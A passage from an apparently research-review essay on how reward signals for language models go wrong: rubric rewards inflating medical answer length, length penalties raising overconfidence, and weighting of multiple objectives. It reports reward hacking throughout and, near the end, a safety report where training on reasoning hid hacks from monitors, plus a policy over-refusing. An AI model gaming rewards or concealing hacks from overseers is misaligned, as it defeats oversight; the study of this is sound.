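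That can explain why the two kinds of judging agreed more often, but not why the answers declined less. The policy was the same one as before, trained on RubricHub's rubrics, and the judges who rated overall quality saw no rubric, so HealthBench's criteria could not have affected either. The more likely reason is that the policy wrote shorter answers to HealthBench's prompts, averaging 3,444 characters instead of 5,778. Testing whether balanced rubrics protect quality would require training one policy on balanced rubrics and another on lopsided ones.

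### Longer answers and more false claims

Over training, the average medical answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues also counted factual claims in answers to 200 prompts at eight points in training. They subtracted each prompt's average over the eight points from its values, so that hard prompts, which tend to have both low scores and many errors, wouldn't distort the comparison. The table shows how strongly the changes correlated, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. The length figures come from 500 prompts.

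| Share of criteria met | Length | Total claims | False claims | Share of claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence-based | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| Absence-based | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

When a policy met more presence-based criteria, it tended to write longer answers with more false claims. The proportion of false claims was no higher, so the increase seems to come from the added length.

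The fall in factual correctness may partly reflect the longer answers. The judges rated correctness by the number of errors, giving a 5 for one or two minor ones and a 3 for three or four, so an answer nearly three times as long will get a lower rating even if its error rate stays the same. This is still a loss, since patients may well care how many false statements they read. But the declines in correctness, conciseness and relevance could largely reflect the same failure, excessive length.

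The correlations are weak evidence about cause. Subtracting each prompt's average removes differences between prompts but not changes over the course of training. Any two things that both increase during training will be correlated, whether or not one causes the other.

Other work supports at least one step in the causal chain, from length to rubric score. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes asking two models for concise, default or detailed answers to the same clinical cases. The median length roughly tripled or quadrupled from concise to detailed, and both models' scores rose with it. Because this was an experiment, it shows that asking for more detail raises the score, but it doesn't show that the extra material was useless.

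Some developers now correct HealthBench scores for length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula for one version of the benchmark as

adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (length in characters − 2,000)

so each extra thousand characters costs about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is enough to change rankings. Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6-sol by 67.9 to 62.4 (out of 100) before the correction and trails it by 57.8 to 59.1 afterwards.

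Mahmoud and colleagues' policy gained 0.096 on HealthBench while its answers grew by 1,377 characters. This length correction would remove 0.04 of that gain, and the harsher one used for a set of harder questions would remove all of it. These are rough estimates, because both corrections were designed for other versions of HealthBench, but a good part of the gain may just reflect longer answers.

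Rubric training doesn't always make answers longer. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), a health model's average answer shrank from 683 to 425 tokens after training on human-written rubrics. The model's developers warn that shorter answers can still be a way of gaming the rubric. Excess length also isn't the whole problem. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, halving the limit on answer length made answers 42% shorter, but the score on the physicians' criteria rose only from 26.0 to 27.1.

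### Adding the missing criteria

If leaving criteria out of the reward causes the decline, adding them should reduce it. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this but name it as a next step. Ryu and colleagues tested it with the same base model and the same source of rubrics, but a different training judge.

They first reproduced the problem in a more severe form. After training on the ordinary medical rubrics, the policy won only 3.1% of comparisons with the untrained model, and its conciseness rating fell from 5.58 to 1.14. When asked whether allergies cause coughing, it answered, signed off with "Stay well!", and then began a longer answer to the same question, repeating this several times. Its answers averaged 9,195 characters, about as much as the 2,000-token limit allows, so they might have been longer without the limit.

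Ryu and colleagues then tried several changes to the reward. One was to add two general criteria to every rubric, requiring that every part of the answer be necessary and every claim correct. Another was to increase the weight of the absence-based criteria already there. A third change, which they call FORK, added a separate score for precision. For this, a judge divides the answer into sentences and calculates the share that are both true and needed to meet some criterion in the rubric. The reward is then

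2 × precision × rubric score ÷ (precision + rubric score)

which is low if either score is low.

| Reward | Rubric score | Win rate on RubricHub | Win rate on HealthBench | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | – | – | 2,432 |
| Ordinary rubric | 35.7% | 3.1% | 7.1% | 9,195 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 4.3% | 18.5% | 8,457 |
| Absence-based criteria weighted more | 36.4% | 8.5% | 6.3% | 9,106 |
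| Precision score added | 32.5% | 68.0% | 74.1% | 3,533 |

Adding two general criteria that named the missing qualities raised the overall rating only from 3.29 to 3.79, still well below the untrained model's 4.94. The rating for factual correctness didn't improve at all, although one of the new criteria required it. This is evidence against the simplest version of the coverage view, that a quality should recover once the reward scores it.

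The way GRPO works suggests why. Each new criterion is all or nothing, and a single unnecessary sentence or false claim fails it, so a long answer is very likely to fail. If all 16 sampled answers to a prompt fail a criterion, it has no influence on training. Two criteria may also carry too little weight in a rubric that already has about 26. And the training judge wasn't very good at recognising unnecessary material, as its decisions correlated at only 0.53 with those of stronger models.

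*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* got a better result by adding a new, more heavily weighted criterion. It required answers to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking, and it carried between a fifth and a half of the original rubric's total weight. The score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 34.2, recovering a little under a third of the loss. This may overstate the improvement, because the new criterion requires nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria.

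The precision score succeeded where the two general criteria failed, although they also target truth and necessity. Unlike an all-or-nothing criterion, it rises a little with every unnecessary sentence the policy removes, so the sampled answers nearly always get different scores. It also has as much influence on the reward as the entire rubric. When Ryu and colleagues replaced their formula with a plain average of the two scores, precision was 55.3%, compared with 53.2% under the formula, but the rubric score fell to 26.2%. They don't report a win rate for the plain average, but the precision result suggests that a sum can protect a quality if that quality gets a finely graded score and enough weight.

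These results support the view that omission is a large part of the cause, provided that omission includes scoring a quality too coarsely or giving it too little weight to matter. The evaluation somewhat favours the precision score, because its judges looked for the false and unnecessary content that the score penalises. But the policy also improved on qualities the score doesn't target. Completeness was rated 5.73, compared with 5.34 under the ordinary rubric, and safety was rated 6.06, compared with 4.98 under the ordinary rubric and 5.46 before training. None of the five ratings was lower than under the ordinary rubric, so there is no sign here that the damage moved to another quality, though it could have moved to one that nobody rated, such as whether the policy's answers express uncertainty when they should.

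## When penalising one fault produces another

The best evidence that penalising one fault can produce another comes from Lamparth and colleagues, who tested a length penalty that made answers shorter but also less accurate and more overconfident. They call this reward bias substitution, where a developer corrects one bias and training exploits another instead. A bias here is a feature that the reward favours even though it doesn't make an answer better, such as length or a confident tone.

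### A penalty as an extra score

The experiment starts with an ordinary reward model and subtracts a charge for length:

corrected reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens ÷ 100)

A length penalty makes the reward a weighted sum of two scores, the original score and a brevity score with weight λ. With λ = 8, every extra hundred tokens lowers the reward by 8 points. Penalising a fault therefore adds an attribute to the reward, and it should have the same benefits and risks as adding a criterion to a rubric.

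Unlike a new criterion, a length penalty partly cancels an existing bias, because reward models usually respond to length already, often by favouring longer answers. If the penalty's weight, λ, is too small, some of that bias remains, and if it is too large, useful detail lowers the reward. Many published corrections estimate the right size by measuring how strongly the reward depends on length in some collection of answers, then subtract that much. ArmoRM's correction for verbosity works roughly this way.

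### The experiment with length penalties

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on general chat prompts, using a small KL penalty and capping answers at 256 tokens. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting with four random seeds.

They then gave each trained policy 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test and 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. For TriviaQA, the policy had to write its own answer and state the probability that the answer was right. In another test, they challenged the policy's answers and counted how often it gave up a correct one.

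| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Confidence as a guide to correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers given up when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

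Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The row below it gives the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

With the strongest penalty, answers were 34 tokens shorter than with no penalty, but TriviaQA accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Stated confidence rose slightly and became a poorer guide to which answers were right. All these changes were statistically significant. With λ = 4, accuracy and confidence moved in the same directions, but by too little to rule out chance. Policies trained without a penalty were about as accurate and confident as the starting model, so the penalty, not reinforcement learning in general, must have caused the damage.

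The policy became more overconfident mainly because it got more answers wrong. The gap between its average confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and higher confidence accounts for only 0.04 of that increase.

The size of the loss is uncertain. The 95% interval for accuracy with the strongest penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52, which suggests that the four runs differed a lot. All four used the same starting model, reward model and set of prompts. Refusals to answer would also lower accuracy without adding false statements. Lamparth and colleagues didn't count refusals, though they think it unlikely that these explain the loss.

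Training without a penalty also added little length to correct, taking answers only from 192 tokens to 204. The strongest penalty cut them to well below their original length. A developer who only wanted to stop the growth would probably have chosen a penalty close to λ = 4, where the harm is smaller and less certain. So the experiment shows that a strong penalty can do this damage, but not that a carefully chosen one usually will.

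The loss of accuracy may also be a bad trade-off between scored attributes rather than displacement onto an omitted one. The reward model was trained on human preferences, which presumably favour accuracy to some extent. If so, the reward included accuracy, and training may have reduced it because brevity now raised the reward more. Honest confidence is more likely to have been omitted, but it changed less. In either case, training stopped far short of full optimisation, so further training could have done more damage.

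### Why shorter answers might be more confident

Lamparth and colleagues think the link is hedging. An uncertain model tends to qualify its statements, which takes extra words, so a length penalty lowers the reward for expressing uncertainty. If the reward model already scores hedged answers lower, both it and the length penalty train the policy to stop hedging.

Reward models do seem to score hedged answers lower. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers and had five reward models score them. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When the correct answer contained the hedge, the models' accuracy at choosing it over wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6%. One of the five was the Skywork model from the length experiment, which at the time ranked first on RewardBench2, the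 successor to RewardBench.

This explanation is plausible but untested. Nobody measured whether the penalised policies hedged less during training, or whether the reward model scored them higher for sounding sure. It also explains the small rise in confidence better than the large fall in accuracy, since removing "I'm not sure" from an answer doesn't make the answer wrong.

### Five possible outcomes

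A correction can change the overall quality of the answers as well as biases it didn't target. Lamparth and colleagues classify corrections by these two effects, comparing a policy trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original.

| Outcome | True utility | Biases the correction didn't target |
|---|---|---|
| Success | rises | unchanged |
| Contaminated success | rises | at least one changes |
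| Substitution | falls or stays the same | at least one changes |
| Overcorrection | falls | unchanged |
| No effect | stays the same | unchanged |

They count the run with λ = 8 as substitution because TriviaQA accuracy fell and stated confidence rose. If confidence had stayed at 0.80, the same loss of accuracy would have counted as overcorrection. The label therefore depends on a 0.04 rise in confidence, but a developer deciding whether to use the penalty should care much more about the 0.15 loss of accuracy.

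The definition is also rather broad. It includes any change in another bias, in either direction, so a correction that lowered true utility and happened to reduce flattery would count as a substitution. The displacement view depends on whether another quality got worse.

A correction's effect can also depend on which answers the developer used to estimate it. For example, human annotators and language-model judges may respond differently to length, so a correction fitted to one group's ratings may not suit the other's.

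### Why a fixed set of answers can't tell them apart

Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed collection can't identify the outcome, because such tests leave out the starting model. Under a KL penalty, the same corrected reward can produce different policies from different starting models.

The proof uses a simple setting where the features of the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. From their equations, removing the length term from the reward changes the average of any other feature by

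−(weight on length ÷ β) × covariance of that feature with length

across the starting model's answers. The covariance is positive if the feature tends to rise with length and negative if it tends to fall. The same formula gives the change in true utility.

Suppose the weight on length and β are both 1. If shorter answers from the starting model tend to be more confident, with a covariance of −0.5 between confidence and length, then removing the length term raises average confidence by 0.5. If confidence is unrelated to length, average confidence doesn't change. True utility rises by 0.3 if its covariance with length is −0.3, and falls by 0.3 if the covariance is +0.3. These possibilities combine to give four starting models, and the same correction is a success for one, a contaminated success for another, a substitution for a third and an overcorrection for the fourth.

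A benchmark made of other models' answers gives the same result in all four cases because its answers and the two rewards don't change. Adding more of these answers, or scoring more of their features, doesn't solve the problem.

Tests of ranking also can't detect a change in the scale of the rewards. If a correction halves every reward, the order of the answers stays the same, but in the formula this has the same effect as doubling β, so the policy moves less from its starting point. GRPO should largely avoid this problem because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards.

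The formula also suggests a simple check to run before adding a length penalty. A developer could sample answers from the starting model and see which unwanted features are more common in shorter ones. This would give only a first estimate, because real answers don't follow a normal distribution and the relationships may change as training changes the model.

The theorem shows that fixed benchmarks can't guarantee a particular outcome, but they may still be right more often than not. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained ten reward models and compared their accuracy on RewardBench with how well policies did under them. The rank correlation was 0.75 when the reward model picked the best of several sampled answers and 0.61 under PPO. These correlations make the benchmark useful for choosing between reward models, but they are too weak to show that a correction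 has done no harm elsewhere.

### Length and flattery

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is another bias that a length penalty might make worse. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum about personal conflicts. The forum's users had judged every poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post. This is plausible, since disagreeing politely takes some explanation.

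By the covariance formula, penalising length in these models should make them endorse bad behaviour more often. But the evidence is only a correlation, and it depends on the measure of sycophancy. When the models gave a separate yes-or-no verdict on whether the person was at fault, the verdicts did not reliably correlate with the length of the longer responses.

The length-penalty experiment didn't show an increase in sycophancy either. When challenged, policies gave up a 0.58 share of their correct answers without a penalty, 0.65 with λ = 4 and 0.60 with λ = 8, and the differences were not significant. Giving in to a challenge isn't the same as endorsing someone's behaviour, and the starting model already gave in so often that it may have had little room to get worse. Still, a connection between two features in existing answers is not enough to predict that penalising one will affect the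 other.

### Two published corrections under selection

To see whether the weakness of fixed tests matters in practice, Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two published corrections for length bias. For each prompt, a small model wrote 64 answers and a reward model chose the one it scored highest. This can stand in for training, which also favours answers the reward model scores highly, and it takes less compute. They ran the test with the same five reward models as *One Bias After Another*.

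One of the corrections fits a curve to the relationship between reward and length across answers to many prompts, then subtracts it. On general prompts, this cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But the reward model is only used to compare answers to the same prompt, and among those the average strength of the correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116 on general prompts and from 0.076 to 0.096 on mathematics problems.

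After this correction, the chosen answers were better with two of the five reward models, worse with two, and about the same with the other. These differences were under two percentage points in length-adjusted comparisons. On mathematics, however, accuracy with one reward model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

The other correction, from Fein and colleagues, changes the reward model's activations. They average the activations for long correct answers, subtract the average for short correct ones, and treat the difference as a direction that represents length. They then remove that direction from the activations before the model computes its score. In the re-test, this weakened the correlation within prompts for all five reward models on general prompts. The chosen answers improved for four of the models, with win rates of 51.5% to 54.4% against the answers chosen without the correction, but got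 worse for the fifth (46.2%).

These results support the claim that a correction can pass its own test and still make selection worse. They don't show that the fault moved to another quality, because the re-test measured only length and overall quality. Overcorrection could equally explain the losses.

### Testing the trained policy's own answers

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that an evaluator can distinguish the outcomes by training one policy on the original reward and another on the corrected one, then comparing both policies' answers on true utility and on each bias the correction didn't target. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by these same quantities. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with at least two different starting models.

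No one can measure true utility directly, so whether a penalty appears harmful can depend on the measure used in its place. Lamparth and colleagues used accuracy on TriviaQA. If they had used MMLU, the strongest penalty would have appeared to do no harm. A team with a single measure of quality could therefore follow the procedure and still approve a harmful correction.

The procedure also covers only the features that someone chose to track. Lamparth and colleagues say that passing the test shows only "no substitution within the measured panel". The procedure also compares averages, so it would miss a policy that became too confident on hard questions and too cautious on easy ones if the two changes cancelled out.

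Correcting several biases at once doesn't remove this limit. A developer might penalise length, flattery and overconfidence together, and check on a fixed set of answers that the reward no longer depends on any of them. The trained policy's answers could still be worse in one of these respects, or in another that the developer didn't penalise.

### How often the fault moves

The 30 works in Lamparth and colleagues' survey don't show how common substitution is. Five have evidence that quality fell in at least one setting, and for two of them that evidence comes from the re-test above. Another twelve report that the trained policy improved, but didn't track enough other features to rule out an unnoticed decline in one of them. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on the quality of the policy's answers. None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence, which suffered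 in the length experiment.

One failure came from balancing the reward model's training data so that long answers had no overall advantage. After PPO training, a judge preferred the resulting policy in 25% of comparisons and a policy trained on the ordinary reward in 45%. The new policy's answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before training, so the correction probably removed useful content. That is harmful, but it gives no reason to think another bias replaced the bias towards length.

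The survey supports the coverage view more than its headline suggests. Most of the works that measured the policy's quality found an overall improvement. Some of these improvements may hide a smaller loss, but a developer would often accept that. The evidence may be somewhat optimistic, since most of it comes from the people who proposed the corrections.

In another study that Lamparth and colleagues cite, a policy trained with a length penalty still got worse late in training, this time by refusing too many requests. The researchers didn't compare its refusals with those of an unpenalised policy, so the penalty may not have caused them. Lamparth and colleagues also cite work on image classifiers, which provides clearer evidence. When researchers stopped a classifier from relying on one misleading cue, it relied more on another that they hadn't labelled.

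But two biases can also have a common source. In another study, training a policy to exploit the reward model's bias toward either long answers or flattery made both faults worse. If both biases come from one weakness in the reward model, correcting one might also reduce the other. The displacement view predicts the opposite. The result probably depends on whether the two faults tend to appear in the same answers.

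### Biases that survive correction

Correcting a bias can also produce the opposite bias. Fein and colleagues had reward models choose between a wrong and a correct answer to a school mathematics problem. The correct answer was either short (about 171 words) or padded (about 477). An older reward model chose the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had selected the training data to remove any preference for verbosity, chose it more often when it was short, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one.

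Fein and colleagues reduced biases related to length, hedging and answer order by removing a single direction from the reward model's activations. This didn't significantly lower accuracy on RewardBench2. The same method did little to reduce sycophancy or a newly found tendency to favour or penalise the writing styles of particular language models. They suggest that these two biases depend on context in ways that one direction can't capture.

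So the faults that remain after a round of corrections may be the ones that are hardest to name and measure. This is a concern even if no damage moves, because a developer can easily write a penalty for length but would struggle to write one for subtle flattery. (Fein and Lamparth are authors of both papers, so the two sets of findings aren't fully independent.)

Training can also hide a fault instead of removing it. Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run used to estimate the effect of training that acts directly on a model's written reasoning. During the run, wording related to reward hacking fell by 61%, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the amount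 of such wording stayed roughly constant.

The most useful follow-up to the length experiment would be to add a second penalty, for overconfidence, and retrain from the same starting model. If accuracy and confidence recovered and nothing else declined, that would support the view that wider coverage stops the decline. If a third quality got worse, the displacement view would have much stronger support. Lamparth and colleagues penalised only length, so their results are compatible with either view.

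## Why a complete list can still fail through wrong trade-offs

A developer who managed to score every quality people care about would still have to decide how much each one counts. Cross and colleagues study what can happen when that decision is wrong. Their trade-off proxy, like true utility, rises whenever one attribute rises and the rest stay the same, but the rate at which one attribute makes up for another may differ. Neth mentions the simple case of using an unweighted sum in place of a weighted one, though a trade-off proxy doesn't have to be a sum.

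### The Pareto frontier and Theorem 6.1

An outcome is on the Pareto frontier if no attribute can improve without another getting worse. In an example from Cross and colleagues, an AI agent runs a restaurant kitchen on a fixed budget. People care about how many meals it serves and how satisfied customers are, and the agent has accurate data on both. While it wastes money, it can still improve both, so it is below the frontier. Once it spends the whole budget well, it can serve more meals only by buying cheaper ingredients, which lowers satisfaction.

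A trade-off proxy, fully optimised, always leads to the frontier. From anywhere else, the agent could raise one attribute without lowering another, and its reward would go up. This rules out pure waste, but the frontier may contain outcomes that people would hate. Theorem 6.1 says how bad the result can be:

When the set of possible outcomes is bounded, some trade-off proxy leads to an outcome worth at most η if and only if some point on the frontier is worth at most η.

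Here η is any level of true utility below the best possible, including the worst. "Leads to" means that expected true utility ends at or below η wherever optimisation starts and whichever method it uses. "Bounded" means that no attribute can rise or fall without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 fails when utility has a worst possible value, but this theorem still holds, so it can apply to answers marked on a fixed scale.

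The restaurant's frontier includes the point where the agent serves as many meals as possible and gives up satisfaction entirely. Some reward that rises with satisfaction therefore still ends there. To see how, suppose (with invented numbers) that meals m and satisfaction q can take any values from 0 upwards with m² + q² ≤ 100. People value m + q, so the best outcome is about 7.1 of each, worth 14.1. The developer instead uses the reward

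m + q²/40

which goes up whenever either attribute does. Its highest possible value is 10, at m = 10 and q = 0. People get a utility of 10 there, the lowest anywhere on the frontier. If the restaurant began with 6 of each, worth 12, optimisation has made it worse.

That formula is odd, because it gives satisfaction the least weight when there is hardly any. But an ordinary weighted sum can do nearly as much damage. With the reward m + 0.1q, the agent ends at about m = 9.95 and q = 1, worth 10.9.

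### Why the theorem holds

One half of the proof follows from the fact that full optimisation always leads to the frontier. If every frontier point has true utility above η, no trade-off proxy can reduce true utility to η.

For the other half, Cross and colleagues take any frontier point and build a reward that is highest there. With two attributes, the outcomes at least as good as the chosen point on both form a quadrant with that point at its corner. Because the point is on the frontier, no other outcome in the quadrant is possible. They draw a curve (a surface, with more attributes) between the quadrant and the possible outcomes. The curve touches the possible outcomes only at the chosen point, and moving along it, any gain on one attribute comes with a loss on another.

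The reward for an outcome is then the amount by which all its attributes would have to fall together to land on the curve. Every possible outcome except the chosen one lies below the curve, so its reward is negative. The chosen outcome gets zero, so a strong enough optimiser selects it, however little people like it.

### Omission as a weight of zero

The earlier invented example of four equally valued attributes shows how wrong weights relate to missing ones. Its budget is 64 units, each extra point doubles an attribute's cost, and true utility starts at 12 and can reach 16. Suppose the floor is −10 and the proxy reward is

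s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + w × s₄

At full optimisation, each attribute's share of the budget equals its share of the total weight, unless that would put it below its floor. If w is 0.01, the fourth attribute gets 0.01/3.01 of the 64 units, or about 0.21, which puts it at log₂ 0.21, or about −2.2. The other three get 21.3 units each and reach 4.4.

| Weight on the fourth attribute (w) | Fourth attribute | Each of the others | True utility |
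|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (omitted) | −10 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| 0.001 | −5.6 | 4.4 | 7.7 |
| 0.01 | −2.2 | 4.4 | 11.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 14.1 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 2.3 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 6.0 | −0.7 | 3.9 |

When the fourth attribute has a weight of 1%, optimizing the reward leaves people worse off than at the start, even though the reward includes everything they care about. At 10%, they end up much better off. Once the weight is small, each further tenfold cut lowers the fourth attribute by about 3.3 points, until it reaches its floor at a weight of roughly 0.005%. Below that, the outcome is the same as if the developer had left the attribute out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1, which shows that omitted attributes fall to their floors, therefore describes the limiting case of a small weight. A reward with a zero weight isn't strictly a trade-off proxy, which must rise with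 every attribute, but nothing changes abruptly as the weight approaches zero.

Giving an attribute too much weight does similar harm. If the fourth attribute has 100 times the weight of the others, the other three have almost none, and the result is hardly better than omitting the fourth. If the reward includes all four attributes but gives three of them weights of 0.00001 and one a weight of 1, utility ends at −24, the same as when the reward scores only one attribute. That is the worst point on the example's frontier, so no trade-off proxy can do worse.

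### What no choice of weights can select

Sometimes the best outcome is on the frontier, but no weighted sum will select it. Suppose a model can give three answers to a question, and people care about accuracy and brevity, each scored from 0 to 10. A thorough answer scores (10, 0), a balanced one (4, 4) and a terse one (0, 10). All three are on the frontier. If an answer is useless without some of both, so that true utility is accuracy × brevity, the balanced answer is best.

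If accuracy has weight w and brevity has weight 1 − w, the thorough answer gets a reward of 10w, the terse one 10(1 − w), and the balanced one 4. Since 10w and 10(1 − w) add to 10, at least one of them is 5 or more, so the balanced answer never gets the highest reward, whatever the weights are.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains geometrically why a weighted sum of rewards can miss some trade-offs. With two attributes, the weights set the slope of a straight line, and maximising the sum means pushing that line outward until it last touches the set of possible outcomes. If the outer edge of that set, the frontier, bulges outward, every part of it can be reached with some slope. If the frontier has a dent, the line stops at the points on either side and never reaches those inside. *Multicriteria Optimization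 and Decision Making* (2024) points out that when the whole frontier curves inward, only its two ends can maximise the sum.

The rewards in Theorem 6.1 avoid this limit because their contours can curve so that any frontier point, good or bad, scores highest. Tchebycheff scalarisation, a practical rule of this kind, ranks outcomes by their largest weighted shortfall from an ideal, with the smallest ranked first. If the ideal is (10, 10) and the weights are equal, the balanced answer's largest shortfall is 6 and the others' is 10, so the balanced answer ranks first.

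A policy that varies its answers at random can partly escape the limit. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may randomise, and gives a counterexample for policies that may not. In the example above, a model that gives the thorough answer half the time and the terse answer the other half averages (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both attributes. Language models do sample their answers at random, but each user gets a single answer, and in this case it would always be worthless. The dent therefore matters if people want both qualities in every answer, rather than only good averages.

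Randomising also makes it hard to set the balance between thorough and terse answers by adjusting the weights. With equal weights, the thorough answer, the terse answer and every mixture of them get the same reward. With any other weights, the highest reward goes to one of the two extremes.

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects similarly that a sum lets a gain in helpfulness offset a breach of safety or privacy, which should be non-negotiable. That is true of ordinary weights, but a sum can express a firm priority if the scores are capped. If all the other criteria are worth at most 100 points together, a pass-or-fail safety criterion worth 101 points will outweigh them. This works less well for a quality that comes in degrees, because a very large weight on it will cause the other qualities to be neglected, as in the last row of the table.

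### How much should a developer worry?

Theorem 6.1 shows that bad proxies exist but, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge, not whether training would produce one. The proof starts from a bad outcome and builds a reward to fit it, which no developer would do on purpose. Estimating the risk would require knowing how likely each possible reward is. Assuming that simpler rewards are more likely would not settle this if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that computes the reward, because that length depends on the programming language. Cross and colleagues note that the choice of language can make the probability of a given reward as large or as small as one likes.

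The danger also depends on the shape of the set of possible outcomes. Cross and colleagues show that a trade-off proxy can lead to the worst outcome only if the set contains an outcome that is neither better on every attribute nor worse on every attribute than any other. In their example, a tilted rhombus, the outcome people most prefer is at one corner, and the one they least prefer, which scores highest on the proxy, is at the opposite corner. They consider such shapes possible but not very natural. At the other extreme, if one outcome is best on every attribute, every trade-off proxy selects it.

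Something close to this harmless case does occur. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes an automated search for better harnesses, the software through which a language model works as an agent. On the benchmark SecRepoBench, only two harnesses were on the frontier in early rounds, and by the last round a single harness was best on both objectives. The frontier includes only harnesses the search found, but the result shows that two objectives don't have to conflict much in practice.

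The theorem also doesn't explain every failure of a weighted sum. Yuan and colleagues' mathematics models learned to give short, well-formatted wrong answers, even though a correct answer with the same length and format would have earned more. Whenever a model could produce a correct answer, the answer people wanted had the highest reward, but training got stuck before reaching it, though better weights might have helped.

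However, the weights may only need to be roughly right. In the four-attribute example, a weight that is wrong by a factor of three in either direction loses less than 1 point out of 16. Any weight between about 2% of the others' weight and almost 12 times it leaves people better off than at the start. The reward doesn't have to resemble true utility closely either. If the restaurant's customers and owners valued m × q, a developer who used m + q would still get the ideal outcome, because both are highest at the same point on the frontier.

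There is a general reason for this tolerance. If true utility and the proxy are both weighted sums, the loss from optimising the proxy can't exceed the total, over all attributes, of

error in the weight × (highest possible value − lowest possible value)

Suppose people value 1.01a + b, the reward is a + 1.01b, and a and b share a budget of 10. Optimizing this reward moves the entire budget from a to b, but lowers the value to people only from 10.1 to 10. Floors matter here, as they do when the reward omits an attribute, because the same error in the weights can cause a larger loss when an attribute can fall further.

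An error in a reward can look small and still be large compared with the average reward an agent can achieve. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can either stay at an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a means, or pursue the terminal goal that people want. The proxy gives a reward of M at the terminal goal and M/20 at the instrumental one. To pursue the terminal goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state, which brings its average reward below M/20. The best policy under the proxy is therefore to stay at the instrumental goal forever. This isn't quite a trade-off proxy, because it rewards something people don't value for its own sake, but a developer could make the same mistake by judging an error in a weight against the largest reward on offer.

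The proxy must also be close to true utility at every possible outcome, not just most of them. *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, an informal account of Cross and colleagues' research, accepts that closeness everywhere would rule out the most severe failures but doubts that anyone could guarantee it. In one of their examples, an agent controls two railway switches, and people value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for a crash, 0. If the proxy matches the first three values but gives the crash 1.0, an agent that maximizes it will cause the crash. Imprecise weights on accurate scores can't produce an isolated error like this, because the error in the weighted sum changes steadily as the attributes change. But a reward model or judge can make such an error when it assigns the scores, so being able to tolerate imprecise weights doesn't mean we can tolerate imprecise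 scores.

Training results differ on how much a change in reward weights matters. Lu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, using GRPO and fixed weights for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Halving the weight on accuracy from 0.5 to 0.25 left accuracy almost unchanged (0.832 and 0.837) and shortened answers from 701 tokens to 650. These figures are averages over the checkpoints on each run's own frontier, so they exclude checkpoints that did worse on every objective. Wu and colleagues' question-answering policy was far more sensitive, and a small change in its relevance weight upset the balance between objectives.

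## Experiments on how criteria are combined

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* kept the medical criteria fixed and changed the rule for combining the judge's verdicts into one score. This experiment provides the most direct evidence on whether the damage comes from the criteria a rubric leaves out or from how it combines the ones it includes.

Training Qwen3-4B for 300 steps with an ordinary weighted sum raised its rubric score on HealthBench from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the physicians' held-out criteria fell by more than half. The researchers call the held-out score appropriateness because it reflects whether an answer gets the important decision right for the particular user and states it clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the answers on both sets of criteria, so a difference between judges can't explain why one score rose and the other fell.

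### Easy points in place of hard ones

With a weighted sum, a response can make up for a wrong decision by meeting easy criteria, as the car-accident checklist showed. The model will tend to exploit this during training when it already meets the easy criteria reliably but often gets the decision wrong.

Before any training, the team looked for this incentive by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how each edit changed the reward on a 100-point scale. They did the same for two other rules, explained in the next part.

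| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
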